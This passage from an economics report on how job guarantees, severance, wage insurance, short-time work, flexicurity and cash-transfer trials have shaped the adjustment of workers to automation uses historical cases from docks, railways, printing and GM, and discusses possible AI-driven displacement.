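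Containers still caused bitter disputes. The unions banned container ships from the new docks at Tilbury, on the Thames, from January 1968 until April 1970. A 1972 agreement ruled out compulsory redundancy. If a docker's employer went out of business, another employer in the port had to offer him work unless he chose to leave with a payment. *Off the Waterfront* (El-Sahli and Upward, 2017) describes these terms in detail.

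Despite the ban, the register shrank quickly, because employers paid men to leave. Figures in Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, show that about 31,000 dockers took voluntary severance between 1969 and 1980, at a total cost of £119 million. The largest number in a single year, 7,647, left in 1972, the year of the agreement. The average payment rose from about £1,700 in 1969 to £8,400 in 1980, though much of that rise was inflation. Lazear's theory of severance predicts this kind of bargain.

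Containers spread quickly, and by the mid-1970s they carried about 80% of the British trade that could be shipped in them. The National Dock Labour Scheme seems to have influenced where containers landed more than whether Britain used them. Felixstowe had been too small to join the scheme in 1947, so it could hire unregistered men. Within a few years of installing container equipment, it was the country's largest container port.

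In 1947 just over 1% of Britain's roughly 90,000 dockers worked outside the scheme. By 1988 only about 13,600 dockers were left, and 29% of them worked outside it.

The scheme was only part of the reason for the shift. Some of this traffic would have moved anyway, because large ships had too much difficulty reaching the old London docks, and neither London nor Liverpool had good road and rail links. But the rules probably made the decline of the scheme ports harder to stop. A levy on employers paid for the scheme, according to *No more docker jobs for life*, a critical account from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank. Each time a firm failed, the remaining firms had to take on its dockers or pay them to leave, which raised the costs of competing with Felixstowe.

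### What happened when the British guarantee ended

Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the scheme on 3 July 1989. A minister making the government's case for abolition told Parliament that the scheme had cost taxpayers and the industry almost £1 billion (Hansard, *Dock Work Bill*). Dockers who lost their jobs could receive up to £35,000 (Hansard, 1989).

Just over three months later, employers had made 3,938 of the 9,221 registered dockers redundant, and the government had contributed £20,000 for each of them (Hansard, 1989). Ministers had estimated that compensation might cost the state £25 million over three years. By November 1990 it had cost £115 million (Hansard, 1990). More than 7,200 dockers had lost their jobs by 1992.

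A minister said in Hansard (1992) that the number of dockers in the former scheme ports had halved by early 1992, and that productivity had risen by 50% to 100% in some places. He was defending his own government's policy and chose the best examples. Still, a net halving is much larger than the 8% of jobs that ended when Swedish workers lost their protection at 67. This suggests that a guarantee kept through two decades of technical change can preserve a great many jobs that employers no longer want. Surplus labour does not account for all of the difference, because some ports dismissed their whole registered workforce, and the payments gave older men a reason to leave willingly.

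El-Sahli and Upward tracked individual dockers through census records for about 1% of the population of England and Wales, which included 397 men who worked as dockers in 1971. They compared most of these men with others of similar age, skill and region who did manual work outside transport.

| Dockers compared with similar men | 1981, under the guarantee | 1991, after abolition |
|---|---|---|
| In work | 7 points more | No clear difference |
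| Unemployed | 6 points fewer | No clear difference |
| Changed occupation in the previous ten years | 24 points fewer | 11 points more |

The guarantee protected dockers while it lasted, and they did not do noticeably worse than similar men after it ended. But that is a weak test, because unskilled British men did very badly from the 1970s onwards. El-Sahli and Upward's *Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping* (LSE Business Review, 2017) claims only that the dockers did "no worse". The census does not record earnings, so a docker who moved to a job at half his old wage counts as employed. The average docker in the sample was 43 in 1971 and would have been 63 in 1991, so for many of these men the guarantee had lasted nearly to retirement.

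The guarantee gave existing dockers an income but did not provide jobs for the next generation in the same neighbourhoods. Between 1961 and 2001, the share of adults in work fell by about 5 percentage points more in districts with a major port than in other districts, partly because factories near the docks also declined.

### Railway firemen

Firemen fed the fire on steam locomotives. In 1937, US railways agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on most diesel locomotives too, although diesels have no fire to feed. Some states also required one by law. The railways and their customers paid for these jobs. The agreement protected the post, not just the people who held it at the time, so new men could still become firemen.

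The agreement did little to slow the switch to diesels, which had replaced nearly all steam locomotives by 1960. Much of the saving came from cheaper fuel and fewer repairs. As an invented example, suppose a diesel saved 100 a trip on fuel and repairs and would have saved another 30 without the fireman. A railway that had to keep him would still buy the diesel to save the first 100. The guarantee did, however, reduce the gain in output per worker.

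Railways were losing freight to lorries and passengers to cars and aircraft, and by 1959 they wanted to cut firemen's jobs. The dispute nearly led to a national strike, and in 1963 Congress ordered compulsory arbitration. The arbitrators allowed the railways to abolish up to 90% of firemen's posts on freight trains and in yards. Men with at least ten years' service could stay until they left or retired. Those with between two and ten years could stay unless the railway offered them a comparable job, and the railways could dismiss the newest men with severance. In 1972 the railways and the union settled the rest of the dispute by agreeing to eliminate the posts through attrition.

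The arbitrators replaced the permanent post with a job guarantee for the firemen who already held it. If the railways had offered the same guarantee in 1937, they would have employed few unneeded firemen by 1960, and the union would have had little to fight over except the size of its membership.

### New York's newspaper printers

Newspaper printers once set type on Linotype machines, which cast each line in hot metal. An operator could set a few lines a minute, while a computer-driven phototypesetter could set hundreds. In 1962 and 1963, New York's printers stopped the city's main newspapers for 114 days in a strike partly about automation, and their union largely blocked computers for a decade afterwards.

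In 1974 the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* signed an eleven-year contract with the printers' union. The contract let the publishers automate their composing rooms as they wished and guaranteed about 1,800 printers jobs for life. The *Times* printed its last hot-metal edition in July 1978. Many printers retrained to paste up pages by hand, a task that computers later took over as well.

The publishers paid for the guarantee out of what they saved by automating, and they offered printers money to retire early. They did not have to replace anyone who left, so the cost fell every year and the trade effectively closed to young people. The contract gave both sides time, but like any lifetime guarantee from a single company, it was only good for as long as the company survived.

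### The General Motors jobs bank

General Motors (GM) made a similar promise in 1984, when it was installing robots and faced growing competition from Japan. Under its contract with the United Auto Workers, employees with at least a year's service who lost their jobs to new technology, outsourcing or higher productivity stayed on the payroll. They went into a "jobs bank", where they might train, do volunteer work or wait for a vacancy. GM capped its liability at $1 billion over six years, and the first version of the program did not cover layoffs caused by falling sales.

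Later contracts widened the protection, but GM's share of the US car market fell from more than 40% in 1984 to about 22% in 2008, and jobs disappeared faster than workers left on their own. According to press estimates in 2006, the jobs bank cost GM roughly $800 million a year and paid several thousand people most of their normal wages. GM paid tens of thousands of workers to leave that year, which emptied much of the bank. In 2007 the union accepted much lower wages for some new hires. GM closed the bank in February 2009, as a condition of government help, and filed for bankruptcy four months later.

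The jobs bank cost little compared with GM's losses, which exceeded $30 billion in 2008 alone, though it is often cited as a cause of the company's collapse. Its effect on automation is harder to judge. GM had little to gain from a robot if it had to keep paying the person the robot replaced, but the union also had less reason to resist robots. Output per worker could rise quickly on the assembly line but rose less when measured across everyone on the payroll.

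### The current contract on the East Coast docks

The ILA and its employers signed the United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract* (2024) in March 2025. It runs until 30 September 2030 and covers 24,000 workers at ports from Massachusetts to Texas, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. Its article on technology limits automation much more than the West Coast deal of 1960 did:

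- Employers may not develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment. "Fully automated" means "devoid of human interaction".
- They may not operate the cranes that load and unload ships by remote control.
- They may operate new yard cranes remotely, but each needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time.
- They may not introduce other technology that affects staffing until the two sides agree on staffing and protection for workers, or an arbitrator decides.

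The last rule lets the union delay such technology but not veto it. Local negotiators have 120 days to agree. If they don't, a joint committee has 30 days to settle what is left. Any remaining dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator has 30 days after the hearing to rule. An employer could therefore wait seven months plus the length of the hearing. An employer that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withdraw its labour.

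The procedure covers software as well as machinery, so an AI system that planned where to stack containers and cut terminal clerks' hours would presumably have to go through it. FreightWaves reported similar terms for the previous contract, so the ban on full automation is older than recent advances in AI.

Some automation continues, and the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the union won one extra job per semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use, but that terminals with these cranes still need fewer people than they would without the technology. The employers had argued in the United States Maritime Alliance's *How Port Modernization Is Critical* (2024) that most ports cannot get more land, so they need technology to move more cargo through the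 space they have. They got permission to stack containers more densely, and in return they must provide an operator for each busy crane.

Customers pay for much of the workers' protection, as they did in the 1970s. Carriers pay royalties on each ton of containerised cargo that ILA members have not packed or unpacked. Two of these royalties, of $1 a ton each, go to eligible dockers as extra pay. They resemble an automation tax whose revenue goes to the remaining workers instead of the public.

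There are jobs for new recruits under this contract, but on worse terms. Since October 2026 a newcomer has started at $30 an hour, while a docker with four qualifying years earns $54. It is too early to measure the contract's effect on productivity, and the next negotiation could change any of these rules in 2030.

### Why some guarantees let the technology in

These cases are famous, so they may not be representative. Unions strong enough to shut down a port or a newspaper won most of the guarantees. Other workers, such as telephone operators, had no guarantee when machines replaced them. People also remember long strikes and expensive failures better than a firm that quietly kept its staff and retrained them.

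These histories also leave out deals that never happened. *The Modernization of West Coast Longshore Work Rules* (Killingsworth, 1962) described experiments in meatpacking, steel, railways and the docks, but only the docks had produced an agreement by then. The histories can't show how fast containers or diesels would have spread without a guarantee. They can show how particular rules worked, and some differences between the rules seem to matter.

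Guaranteeing jobs to particular workers is easier to combine with new technology than guaranteeing that particular positions will continue to exist. The West Coast deal of 1960 and the printers' contract of 1974 protected a closed list of workers and let the employer reorganise the work around them, so the guarantee cost less as those workers left. The firemen's agreement of 1937 and the present rule of one operator per crane tie positions to machines, so their cost continues after everyone now employed has retired. Closed lists are better for productivity, but they are worse for newcomers, so a union that wants to have members in thirty years has good reason to prefer guaranteed positions.

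Attrition also has to keep pace with automation. West Coast hours fell by about 7% a year between 1966 and 1977, a rate that retirements and resignations can roughly match, especially when older men are offered $13,000 to retire. If AI halved the work in a claims department over the same eleven years, attrition of 8% a year would avoid dismissals. If it halved the work in three years, attrition would remove only 22 posts out of 100, and the insurer would have 28 people to redeploy, pay to leave or keep idle. British employers faced a similar problem and spent £119 million on severance. GM also had to pay workers to leave in 2006, after years of paying idle workers.

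The source of the money mattered as well. A charge per ton brings in more as trade grows, and the West Coast fund also capped what employers could lose. That fund looked generous largely because nobody had to draw on its pay guarantee. At GM, by contrast, falling sales left the company with more idle workers and less money to pay them. An AI fund that collected a share of the savings from each system would avoid GM's problem, but a cap on employers' losses would leave workers with less when displacement turned out worse than expected.

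Competition from employers outside the guarantee did the most damage. Felixstowe could take business from the scheme ports, and foreign carmakers could take it from GM, without the same obligations. The American dock unions avoided this by negotiating guarantees that covered whole coasts, and those guarantees lasted longer. An insurer that promised to keep its claims handlers would face the same risk from a new company that used AI from the start. An industry-wide agreement could remove that risk if it also bound new companies, but policyholders would probably pay for it, as importers did when freight costs did not fall.

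## Studies of job loss: insuring the worker or the job

A job guarantee like the British dockers' is worth most to people who would lose a great deal without it. The dockers' census records left out earnings. Since the early 1990s, economists have used payroll and tax records, which include earnings, to follow people for years after a layoff and measure how much of the loss a benefit or a subsidy restores.

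### What a layoff costs the worker

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) became the model for later studies of job loss. It followed Pennsylvania workers with at least six years at one firm who left it between 1980 and 1986, when its workforce had fallen more than 30% below its earlier peak. Six years later, they were still earning less than similar workers who had kept their jobs, by an amount equal to 25% of their old pay. For the claims handler on 3,000 a month, that would be 750 a month.

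Workers lost earnings even when they found similar work. Manufacturing workers who moved to another manufacturing job lost about a fifth of their expected earnings, and those who left manufacturing lost 38%. Jacobson and colleagues concluded that workers lose something tied to their old employer, but could not identify what. The weak local economy explains only part of the loss. They estimate the average loss would have been 30% smaller if the whole state's labour market had been as strong as Philadelphia's.

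Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used US Social Security records to add up such losses over 20 years. They studied men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and lost the job in a mass layoff. Discounted at 5% a year, the average loss was 1.4 years of pre-layoff pay if national unemployment was below 6% when the layoff occurred, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

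Losses of this size could use up most of what an employer gains from AI. In the worked example from the theory of firing costs, replacing an employee on 50,000 a year gains the employer 73,700 before any restructuring cost. Making up 1.4 years of her pay would take 70,000 of that, and making up 2.8 years would take 140,000. The employer could therefore just about compensate her in good times, but not in a recession. (The comparison is harsh on AI, because the example counts only five years of savings against 20 years of lost earnings.)

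These studies deliberately look at the most damaging kind of job loss. US employers lay off about 7% of their staff every quarter, and Davis and von Wachter think that many of these layoffs, perhaps most, cause little financial hardship. Someone eight months into a job has less to lose than someone who has held it for twelve years. Economic theory, however, tends to understate the losses. The job-search models that Davis and von Wachter tested imply losses less than a quarter as large as the ones they measured, so they advise caution in using such models to judge how policies affect welfare.

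### Who loses most

An average loss of 25% could mean that everyone loses a quarter of their pay or that a few people lose nearly all of it. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023, last revised March 2026) uses Swedish records to examine how much losses vary between workers. It covers about 180,000 people who lost their jobs when 21,000 workplaces closed between 1997 and 2014. On average, they earned 24% less than similar workers one year later and 8% less after ten years.

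Athey and colleagues then used machine learning to predict each person's loss from characteristics such as age, schooling, occupation, industry and local unemployment. The algorithm repeatedly splits workers into two groups, each time using the characteristic and cut-off that make the effect of job loss differ most between them. It then averages the results of 2,000 such sequences. To avoid overstating the accuracy of the predictions, the researchers predicted each person's loss using only data from closures of other workplaces.

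The tenth of workers predicted to fare worst lost 46% of their earnings in the first year, while the tenth predicted to fare best lost 5.9%. Over seven years, the two groups lost a total of 1.98 and 0.36 years of earlier pay, respectively. Much of this variation is among colleagues: within a single closure, the most vulnerable tenth lost 40% on average and the least vulnerable tenth lost 12%.

The people who lost most tended to be older and less educated, with routine jobs, often in manufacturing and in thinly populated areas with high unemployment. Most of their loss came from being out of work rather than from lower pay. They had earned less to begin with and faced a higher risk of losing their jobs. The best rule Athey and colleagues found for directing help using only two characteristics gives priority to older workers in routine occupations. A retention mandate protects a 30-year-old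 engineer as much as a 58-year-old clerk, although the engineer would probably recover quickly from losing the job.

The Swedish figures are also relevant to *The AI Layoff Trap*. In its model, a ban on replacing workers is better than no policy if displaced workers recover 30% of their old wage, as the main example assumes, but not if they recover more than about 64%. Swedish workers who lost their jobs kept about 76% of their expected earnings in the first year and 92% in the tenth year. Even the worst-affected 10% of workers kept 54% in the first year. With these numbers, the model gives little support to a general ban.

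The comparison assumes that AI would displace people one employer at a time, as these closures mostly did. A bookkeeper whose firm closed in 2005 could look for the same work elsewhere in town. If software takes over bookkeeping, other firms will be cutting bookkeepers too. Bookkeepers who are laid off may then lose much more than those in past closures did, and the young, educated, urban workers who came through Swedish closures almost unharmed may fare worse.

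### Effects on health

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked the Pennsylvania records to death records up to 2006. Among men with long service, mortality in the year after displacement was 50% to 100% higher than expected without job loss. If 3 in 1,000 such men would normally die in a year (an invented figure), 4.5 to 6 would die in the year after displacement. The increase shrank over time but was still 10% to 15% after 20 years. If that increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. Mortality rose little among men who lost their jobs near retirement age.

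Firms may dismiss people who are already ill, so Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole workforces, including the people who stayed, at firms that shrank and firms that did not. A firm's choice of whom to dismiss cannot affect this comparison, and the results were consistent with the main finding.

Lower pay may account for much of the long-run effect. Sullivan and von Wachter use the usual relationship between earnings and mortality to calculate that the fall in average earnings could explain 50% to 75% of it, and less stable earnings another 20% to 25%. They do not claim to have proved that this relationship is causal, but if it is, money could prevent many of these deaths, whether it came from a protected job or from the state. Money would do less to prevent the sharp rise in deaths in the first year, which they think may come from acute stress.

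European evidence is mixed. Sullivan and von Wachter cite research that found higher mortality after job loss in Sweden but not in Finland, and worse mental health in Austria but not in Denmark. In the Netherlands, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* found that the sudden closure of a firm raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points. Pennsylvania was in a severe recession, and Americans often lose their health insurance with their jobs, so the American figures may be too high for a country with universal health care.

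### Telephone operators and German robots

Layoffs caused by recessions and failing firms differ from layoffs caused by machines, because a firm that automates is often doing well. Two studies look at automation directly, one covering workers with no job guarantee and the other covering workers with fairly strong protection.

Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced manual switchboards with mechanical switching in more than half of the US telephone network. Because cities switched at different times, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2024) compares cities that had switched with those that had not yet. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. The next generation of young women was still as likely to have a job as before, because clerical and service work grew. But ten years later, women who were already operators when their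 city switched were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work.

Germany showed almost the reverse pattern. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) studied industrial robots in Germany using data from 1994 to 2014. An early presentation of the work, *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs fully offset the loss. Existing manufacturing workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different occupation. Manufacturing jobs disappeared because firms created fewer of them for young people, who turned from vocational training towards university.

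The effect on the pay of those who stayed is less clear. An earlier version, *German Robots*, reported that greater job stability came with lower wages, especially for machine operators with medium skills. The published article emphasises that the new jobs were better by several measures. Both could be true if workers accepted smaller pay rises in return for better and more secure jobs.

The two cases fit the idea that dismissal rules shift the burden of automation from existing workers to newcomers. The 2018 presentation mentions firing costs alongside its finding on retraining within firms. But Germany also has works councils, strong unions and apprenticeships, any of which could explain why firms kept their staff. American firms have recently been hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, even though the United States has no comparable dismissal law.

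These studies suggest that a 20-year-old usually loses less by choosing another occupation than a 50-year-old does by starting again. Swedish workers who lost their jobs show the same difference between young and old. This is a fairly good argument for letting exposed occupations shrink through attrition. The argument depends on other occupations having room for new workers, as offices did for young women in the 1930s and services did in Germany.

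### What wage insurance restores

The United States has used Trade Adjustment Assistance to insure workers displaced by foreign competition. The main version pays extended unemployment benefits while workers retrain. Those aged 50 or over can skip the training and take wage insurance, which covers up to half of the drop in pay for up to two years.

With the extra 300 a month, the claims handler's income rises by 900 instead of 600 when she moves from a benefit of 1,800 to a job at 2,400. The insurance makes her more willing to accept a lower-paid job and gives her a reason to search harder for one. It could also leave her stuck in a bad job after the payments end.

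In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) tested which effect is stronger. They compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50, and so qualified for wage insurance, with people who lost theirs just before. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so they subtracted the change in outcomes at that age among workers whose applications for trade assistance the government had rejected. The data cover 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

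Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but this advantage disappeared after four years. Over those four years, they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, a gain of about 26% over the $68,630 earned by workers just under the age limit. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people ended up in worse jobs, or that the insurance helped them move into growing industries as its supporters had hoped.

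The government came out ahead. Eligible workers claimed less in other benefits and paid more in tax, and together these amounts exceeded the cost of the insurance. Few policies in this field pay for themselves, so the result deserves attention, but there are reasons not to expect it everywhere:

- A small scheme can help its members find jobs that other people would otherwise have taken. Hyman and colleagues note that their calculation leaves this out, and it would matter much more if millions of people had the insurance.
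- Schemes in Canada and Germany had small or unclear effects. Canada required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and few Germans applied.
- The insurance works by speeding up the search for a job, which helps only if there are jobs to find.

Wage insurance also covers only a small part of a lasting loss. The claims handler would receive 300 a month for two years, or 7,200 in total. That equals one year of her 600-a-month pay cut, which might last until she retires.

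### The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance

The evidence on the programme's training is less consistent. An evaluation for the US Department of Labor, published in 2012, found that participants were earning less than similar workers four years later. In earlier work, Hyman compared applicants who happened to get lenient government investigators with those who got strict ones. He found that approved workers earned a total of about $50,000 more over ten years, although the annual gain had disappeared by the end. His comparison is more convincing because the workers did not choose their investigators, whereas people who sign up for years of training may differ from those who don't in ways the records don't show. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that, in Virginia, wage insurance and training may lead to similar employment and earnings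 in the long run. If so, training has the disadvantage of keeping people out of work while it lasts.

Another weakness of Trade Adjustment Assistance was that officials had to decide whether foreign trade had contributed to a job loss before anyone received help. An equivalent programme for AI would require them to decide whether AI had caused a dismissal, which would be at least as hard. In 2016 President Obama proposed avoiding this problem by offering wage insurance to all displaced workers with at least three years in their old job, whatever the reason they lost it, but Congress did not adopt the proposal. The authorisation for Trade Adjustment Assistance lapsed in July 2022, and the government stopped approving new groups of workers.

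### The October 2026 unemployment benefits bill

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026. It would double the usual limit on unemployment benefits from 26 to 52 weeks in a severe downturn (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). The longer limit would apply once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026). The bill would also set federal minimum standards for benefits, which now vary greatly between states.

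Two new payments would reach people the present system misses. A jobseeker's allowance would go to people outside ordinary unemployment insurance, such as gig workers. Transition Wages would support people who lose their jobs to technological change while they learn new skills. Blake says this support would last up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a report that workers who are retraining could receive income support for up to two years.

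The case for longer benefits in a downturn is strong, since the losses that Davis and von Wachter measured were twice as large when unemployment was high. Still, benefits would cover only part of those losses. A worker who received half of their old pay for 52 weeks would get half a year's earnings, compared with an average loss of 2.8 years' earnings.

A trigger of 8.5% is also better suited to recessions than to automation. US unemployment has reached that level only in the worst downturns since the Second World War. AI could eliminate most claims handlers' jobs, or most openings for graduates, while overall unemployment stayed at 5%. Then the claims handler's ordinary benefit would still end after 26 weeks, and any further support would depend on retraining and on showing that she had lost her job to technology. A graduate who had never worked would need the jobseeker's allowance, if its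 rules covered her.

Wyden proposed a separate tax on data centres to raise money, so the package would leave employers free to dismiss people. Neither measure is likely to pass soon because Democrats are in the minority in the Senate, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Paying firms to keep their staff

The state can also subsidise the job itself. During the pandemic, Europe relied mainly on such subsidies, while the United States relied mainly on unemployment benefits. By April 2020, more than 16% of working-age people in Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom were on short-time work or similar schemes. In the United States, the share receiving unemployment benefits had risen from about 2% to 12%.

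*Should We Insure Workers or Jobs during Recessions?* (Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre, 2022) compares the two approaches, using evidence mostly from the recession that began in 2008.

| | Short-time work | Unemployment insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it mostly protected in Germany in 2020 | Established workers with higher incomes | Younger and less educated workers |
| Behaviour that adds to the cost | Firms may cut hours more than necessary | People may search less and stay unemployed longer |
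| Cost to the state of paying out 1 more | About 1.4 in Italy; it paid for itself in Switzerland | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Shocks it suits | Large and temporary | Lasting |

Short-time work is cheap by this measure largely because every layoff it prevents saves the state an unemployment benefit. That saving depends on the scheme preventing layoffs, and there is good evidence that it did in Italy and Switzerland. Eligibility in Italy depended on a firm's size and industry, so Giupponi and Landais compared eligible firms with similar ineligible ones. In firms that used the scheme, hours per employee fell by 40% and the number of employees was higher by a similar proportion. In Switzerland, firms whose applications succeeded dismissed far fewer people than firms whose applications failed.

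These subsidies make sense when a firm wants to keep its staff but temporarily lacks the cash to pay them. Italian firms that were short of cash used the scheme more, and each subsidised hour saved more jobs in those firms. An insurer that replaces claims handlers with AI dismisses them because it makes more money without them, not because it is short of cash.

How a government distributes the money also matters. In 2020 Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent about $800 billion to mostly small firms and forgave the loans if the firms spent enough of the money on wages. David Autor and nine co-authors estimated in 2022 that the programme cost between $169,000 and $258,000 for each job it preserved for a year, several times what such a job usually pays. Only about a quarter to a third of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

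The cost was so high because nearly every small firm qualified, including those that would have kept everyone anyway. If a firm of 20 would have laid off two people, a subsidy for its whole payroll pays for ten jobs for every one it saves. Short-time work avoids much of this waste because a firm has to cut hours to get the money, which a busy firm does not want to do. New Jersey's proposed tax credit for employers who adopt AI has the same flaw as the Paycheck Protection Program.

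### When the work does not come back

The same subsidy can be a good investment in a slump but a poor one after automation. Suppose a department of ten claims handlers, each paid 3,000 a month, loses 40% of its work. The insurer cuts everyone's hours by 40%, and the state replaces 80% of the lost pay, which is the Italian rate before its cap. The subsidy costs 960 per person each month, or 115,200 for the department over a year.

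If a recession caused the loss of work and ends within the year, all ten people return to full hours. The insurer avoids the cost of hiring and training replacements, and nobody suffers the long-term losses that follow a layoff. If AI now does the work, the insurer still needs only six people when the subsidy ends, so it dismisses four, a year later than it otherwise would have. Six months of unemployment benefit for those four, at 1,800 a month each, would have cost the state 43,200.

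Germany and Italy show a similar contrast in practice. After the 2008 crisis, German workers who went on short-time work had fully recovered their incomes within three years. Italy's slump lasted much longer, and firms do not keep staff indefinitely when work does not return. After three years, the incomes of Italy's short-time workers were still 30% lower, approaching those of people who had lost their jobs outright.

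A subsidy can also keep workers at one firm when other firms need them. Giupponi and colleagues report that Italian firms with below-median productivity before the recession were twice as likely to use the scheme, and that it saved fewer jobs in those firms. Highly productive firms grew more slowly in areas where more firms had access to it. The effect was small, but far fewer people were on the scheme then than in 2020, and a programme for everyone whose work AI can do might be even larger.

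The extra year can be useful. Some of the ten claims handlers might retire or resign during it, and others could train or look for work while still employed, which may be easier than searching while unemployed. A time-limited subsidy that required training could therefore help with automation. It would only make workers' exit from their jobs more orderly, though, and a government should compare its cost with that of other ways to do so.

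### Danish flexicurity

Denmark's system insures the worker and makes relatively little effort to save the job. A Danish office worker with four years' service is entitled to four months' notice, compared with an OECD average of 1.3 months. Dismissal is still easy because severance is small, compensation for unfair dismissal is modest and courts rarely give anyone their job back. An employer can predict the cost fairly well and knows that it is limited in time.

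A dismissed worker can then draw unemployment benefit if she has belonged to an unemployment insurance fund, normally for at least a year, and has earned enough. Membership is voluntary, and most Danish workers join. The benefit replaces up to 90% of earlier pay for up to two years within a three-year period. The well-known 90% rate is somewhat misleading because the benefit is capped at about 21,000 kroner (2,800 euros) a month, as of 2025. Someone who earned 23,000 kroner a month gets close to 90%, while someone who earned 42,000 gets half. Since 2023, people with a steady work record have had a higher cap for the first three months.

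In return, she has to look for work, attend meetings and take part in training or subsidised work if the authorities require it. Generous benefits tend to lengthen unemployment, and these duties limit that effect, but they also cost money. In the years before the pandemic, Denmark spent roughly 3% of GDP a year on unemployment benefits and active help, more than half of it on active help. The United States spent about 0.25%. Taxpayers and fund members pay nearly all of the Danish cost, so an employer that dismisses someone leaves most of the expense to others. Blanchard and Tirole's layoff tax would shift more of it to the employer without limiting the employer's freedom to dismiss.

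Antoine Bertheau and co-authors applied the same method to records from seven countries and found that displaced workers in Denmark and Sweden had the smallest earnings losses. Losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were about three times as large, mainly because displaced workers there were less likely to find another job. Denmark's result is encouraging for flexicurity, but Sweden did about as well with stricter dismissal law, so generous support and a healthy demand for labour may matter more than easy dismissal.

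Flexicurity also covers some of the young people whom AI may be keeping out of work. Danish graduates who join a fund soon after finishing their education can claim unemployment benefits even if they have never had a job, at a lower rate and for up to a year. Few other countries offer this.

The system has never faced a large and lasting fall in the demand for labour. It relies on dismissed workers finding new jobs within two years, after which they may have to depend on much less generous social assistance. Its cost also rises quickly with unemployment. If another 100,000 Danes, about 3% of those in work, drew the ordinary maximum benefit for a year, this would cost about 25 billion kroner, or nearly 1% of GDP. The state would recover part of that by taxing the benefits, but it would lose the tax on the workers' old wages.

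## Experiments with cash, public dividends and paid work

If AI left too few jobs for flexicurity to work, many people would need a basic income or a dividend from a public equity scheme. Researchers have tested regular cash payments in randomised trials, and Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Other trials have given people paid work, and their results help show how much of a job's value money can replace.

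### Three trials of monthly cash

From 2020 to 2023, two American non-profit organisations ran an experiment with people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. They randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. The larger payment added about 40% to the average household's income. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked somewhat less and that their partners cut their hours by about as much. Households earned about 28 cents less for each dollar they received, so a $1,000 payment raised their total income by about $720.

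Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no clear increase in studying, starting businesses or holding out for better jobs, which supporters of cash payments often hope to see. They can also rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a summary by the group behind the study, gives a smaller gap in employment, with 72% of recipients and 74% of the control group in work at the end. Payroll records seem to show a larger effect than people's own answers do.

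In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 107 people 1,200 euros a month for three years from 2021. They all lived alone on modest incomes, and none was unemployed at the start. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no change in how many of them worked. But with so few recipients, the true effect could be up to 5 percentage points in either direction, so this result is compatible with the American one. Working hours fell by about the same amount in both countries.

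In a trial in 2017 and 2018, Finland's government paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month, about the same as their previous basic unemployment benefit, and let them keep the money if they found work. Most recipients therefore had little extra income but a stronger reason to take a job.

| | United States | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000, aged 21 to 40 | 107, aged 21 to 40 | 2,000, aged 25 to 58 |
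| Payment per month | $1,000 for three years | 1,200 euros for three years | 560 euros for two years |
| Effect on employment | 4.1 points lower | No change found | No clear change in year one; about 6 more days of work in year two |
| Effect on weekly hours | 1 to 2 fewer | 1.3 fewer | Not comparable |
| Wellbeing | Higher in year one only | Higher throughout, and 18 months afterwards | Higher in a survey near the end |

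The Finnish gain of six days is hard to interpret because the government tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits in the second year, which affected the control group more. The evidence on wellbeing is also weak, since most people invited to take the survey did not respond.

The German and American results for wellbeing conflict. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) report in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* that life satisfaction in the German experiment rose by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the control group to about the 67th percentile. About nine-tenths of the overall gain in mental health and wellbeing remained after the payments ended. In the United States, the early gains had disappeared by the second year.

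Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the American payments were shared among more people. The average recipient's household had three members, so $1,000 came to about $333 each, while a German living alone controlled the whole payment. The Germans also had near-universal health insurance and had saved about a third of the money, which may explain why the benefit outlasted the payments. These explanations are plausible, but neither trial tested them.

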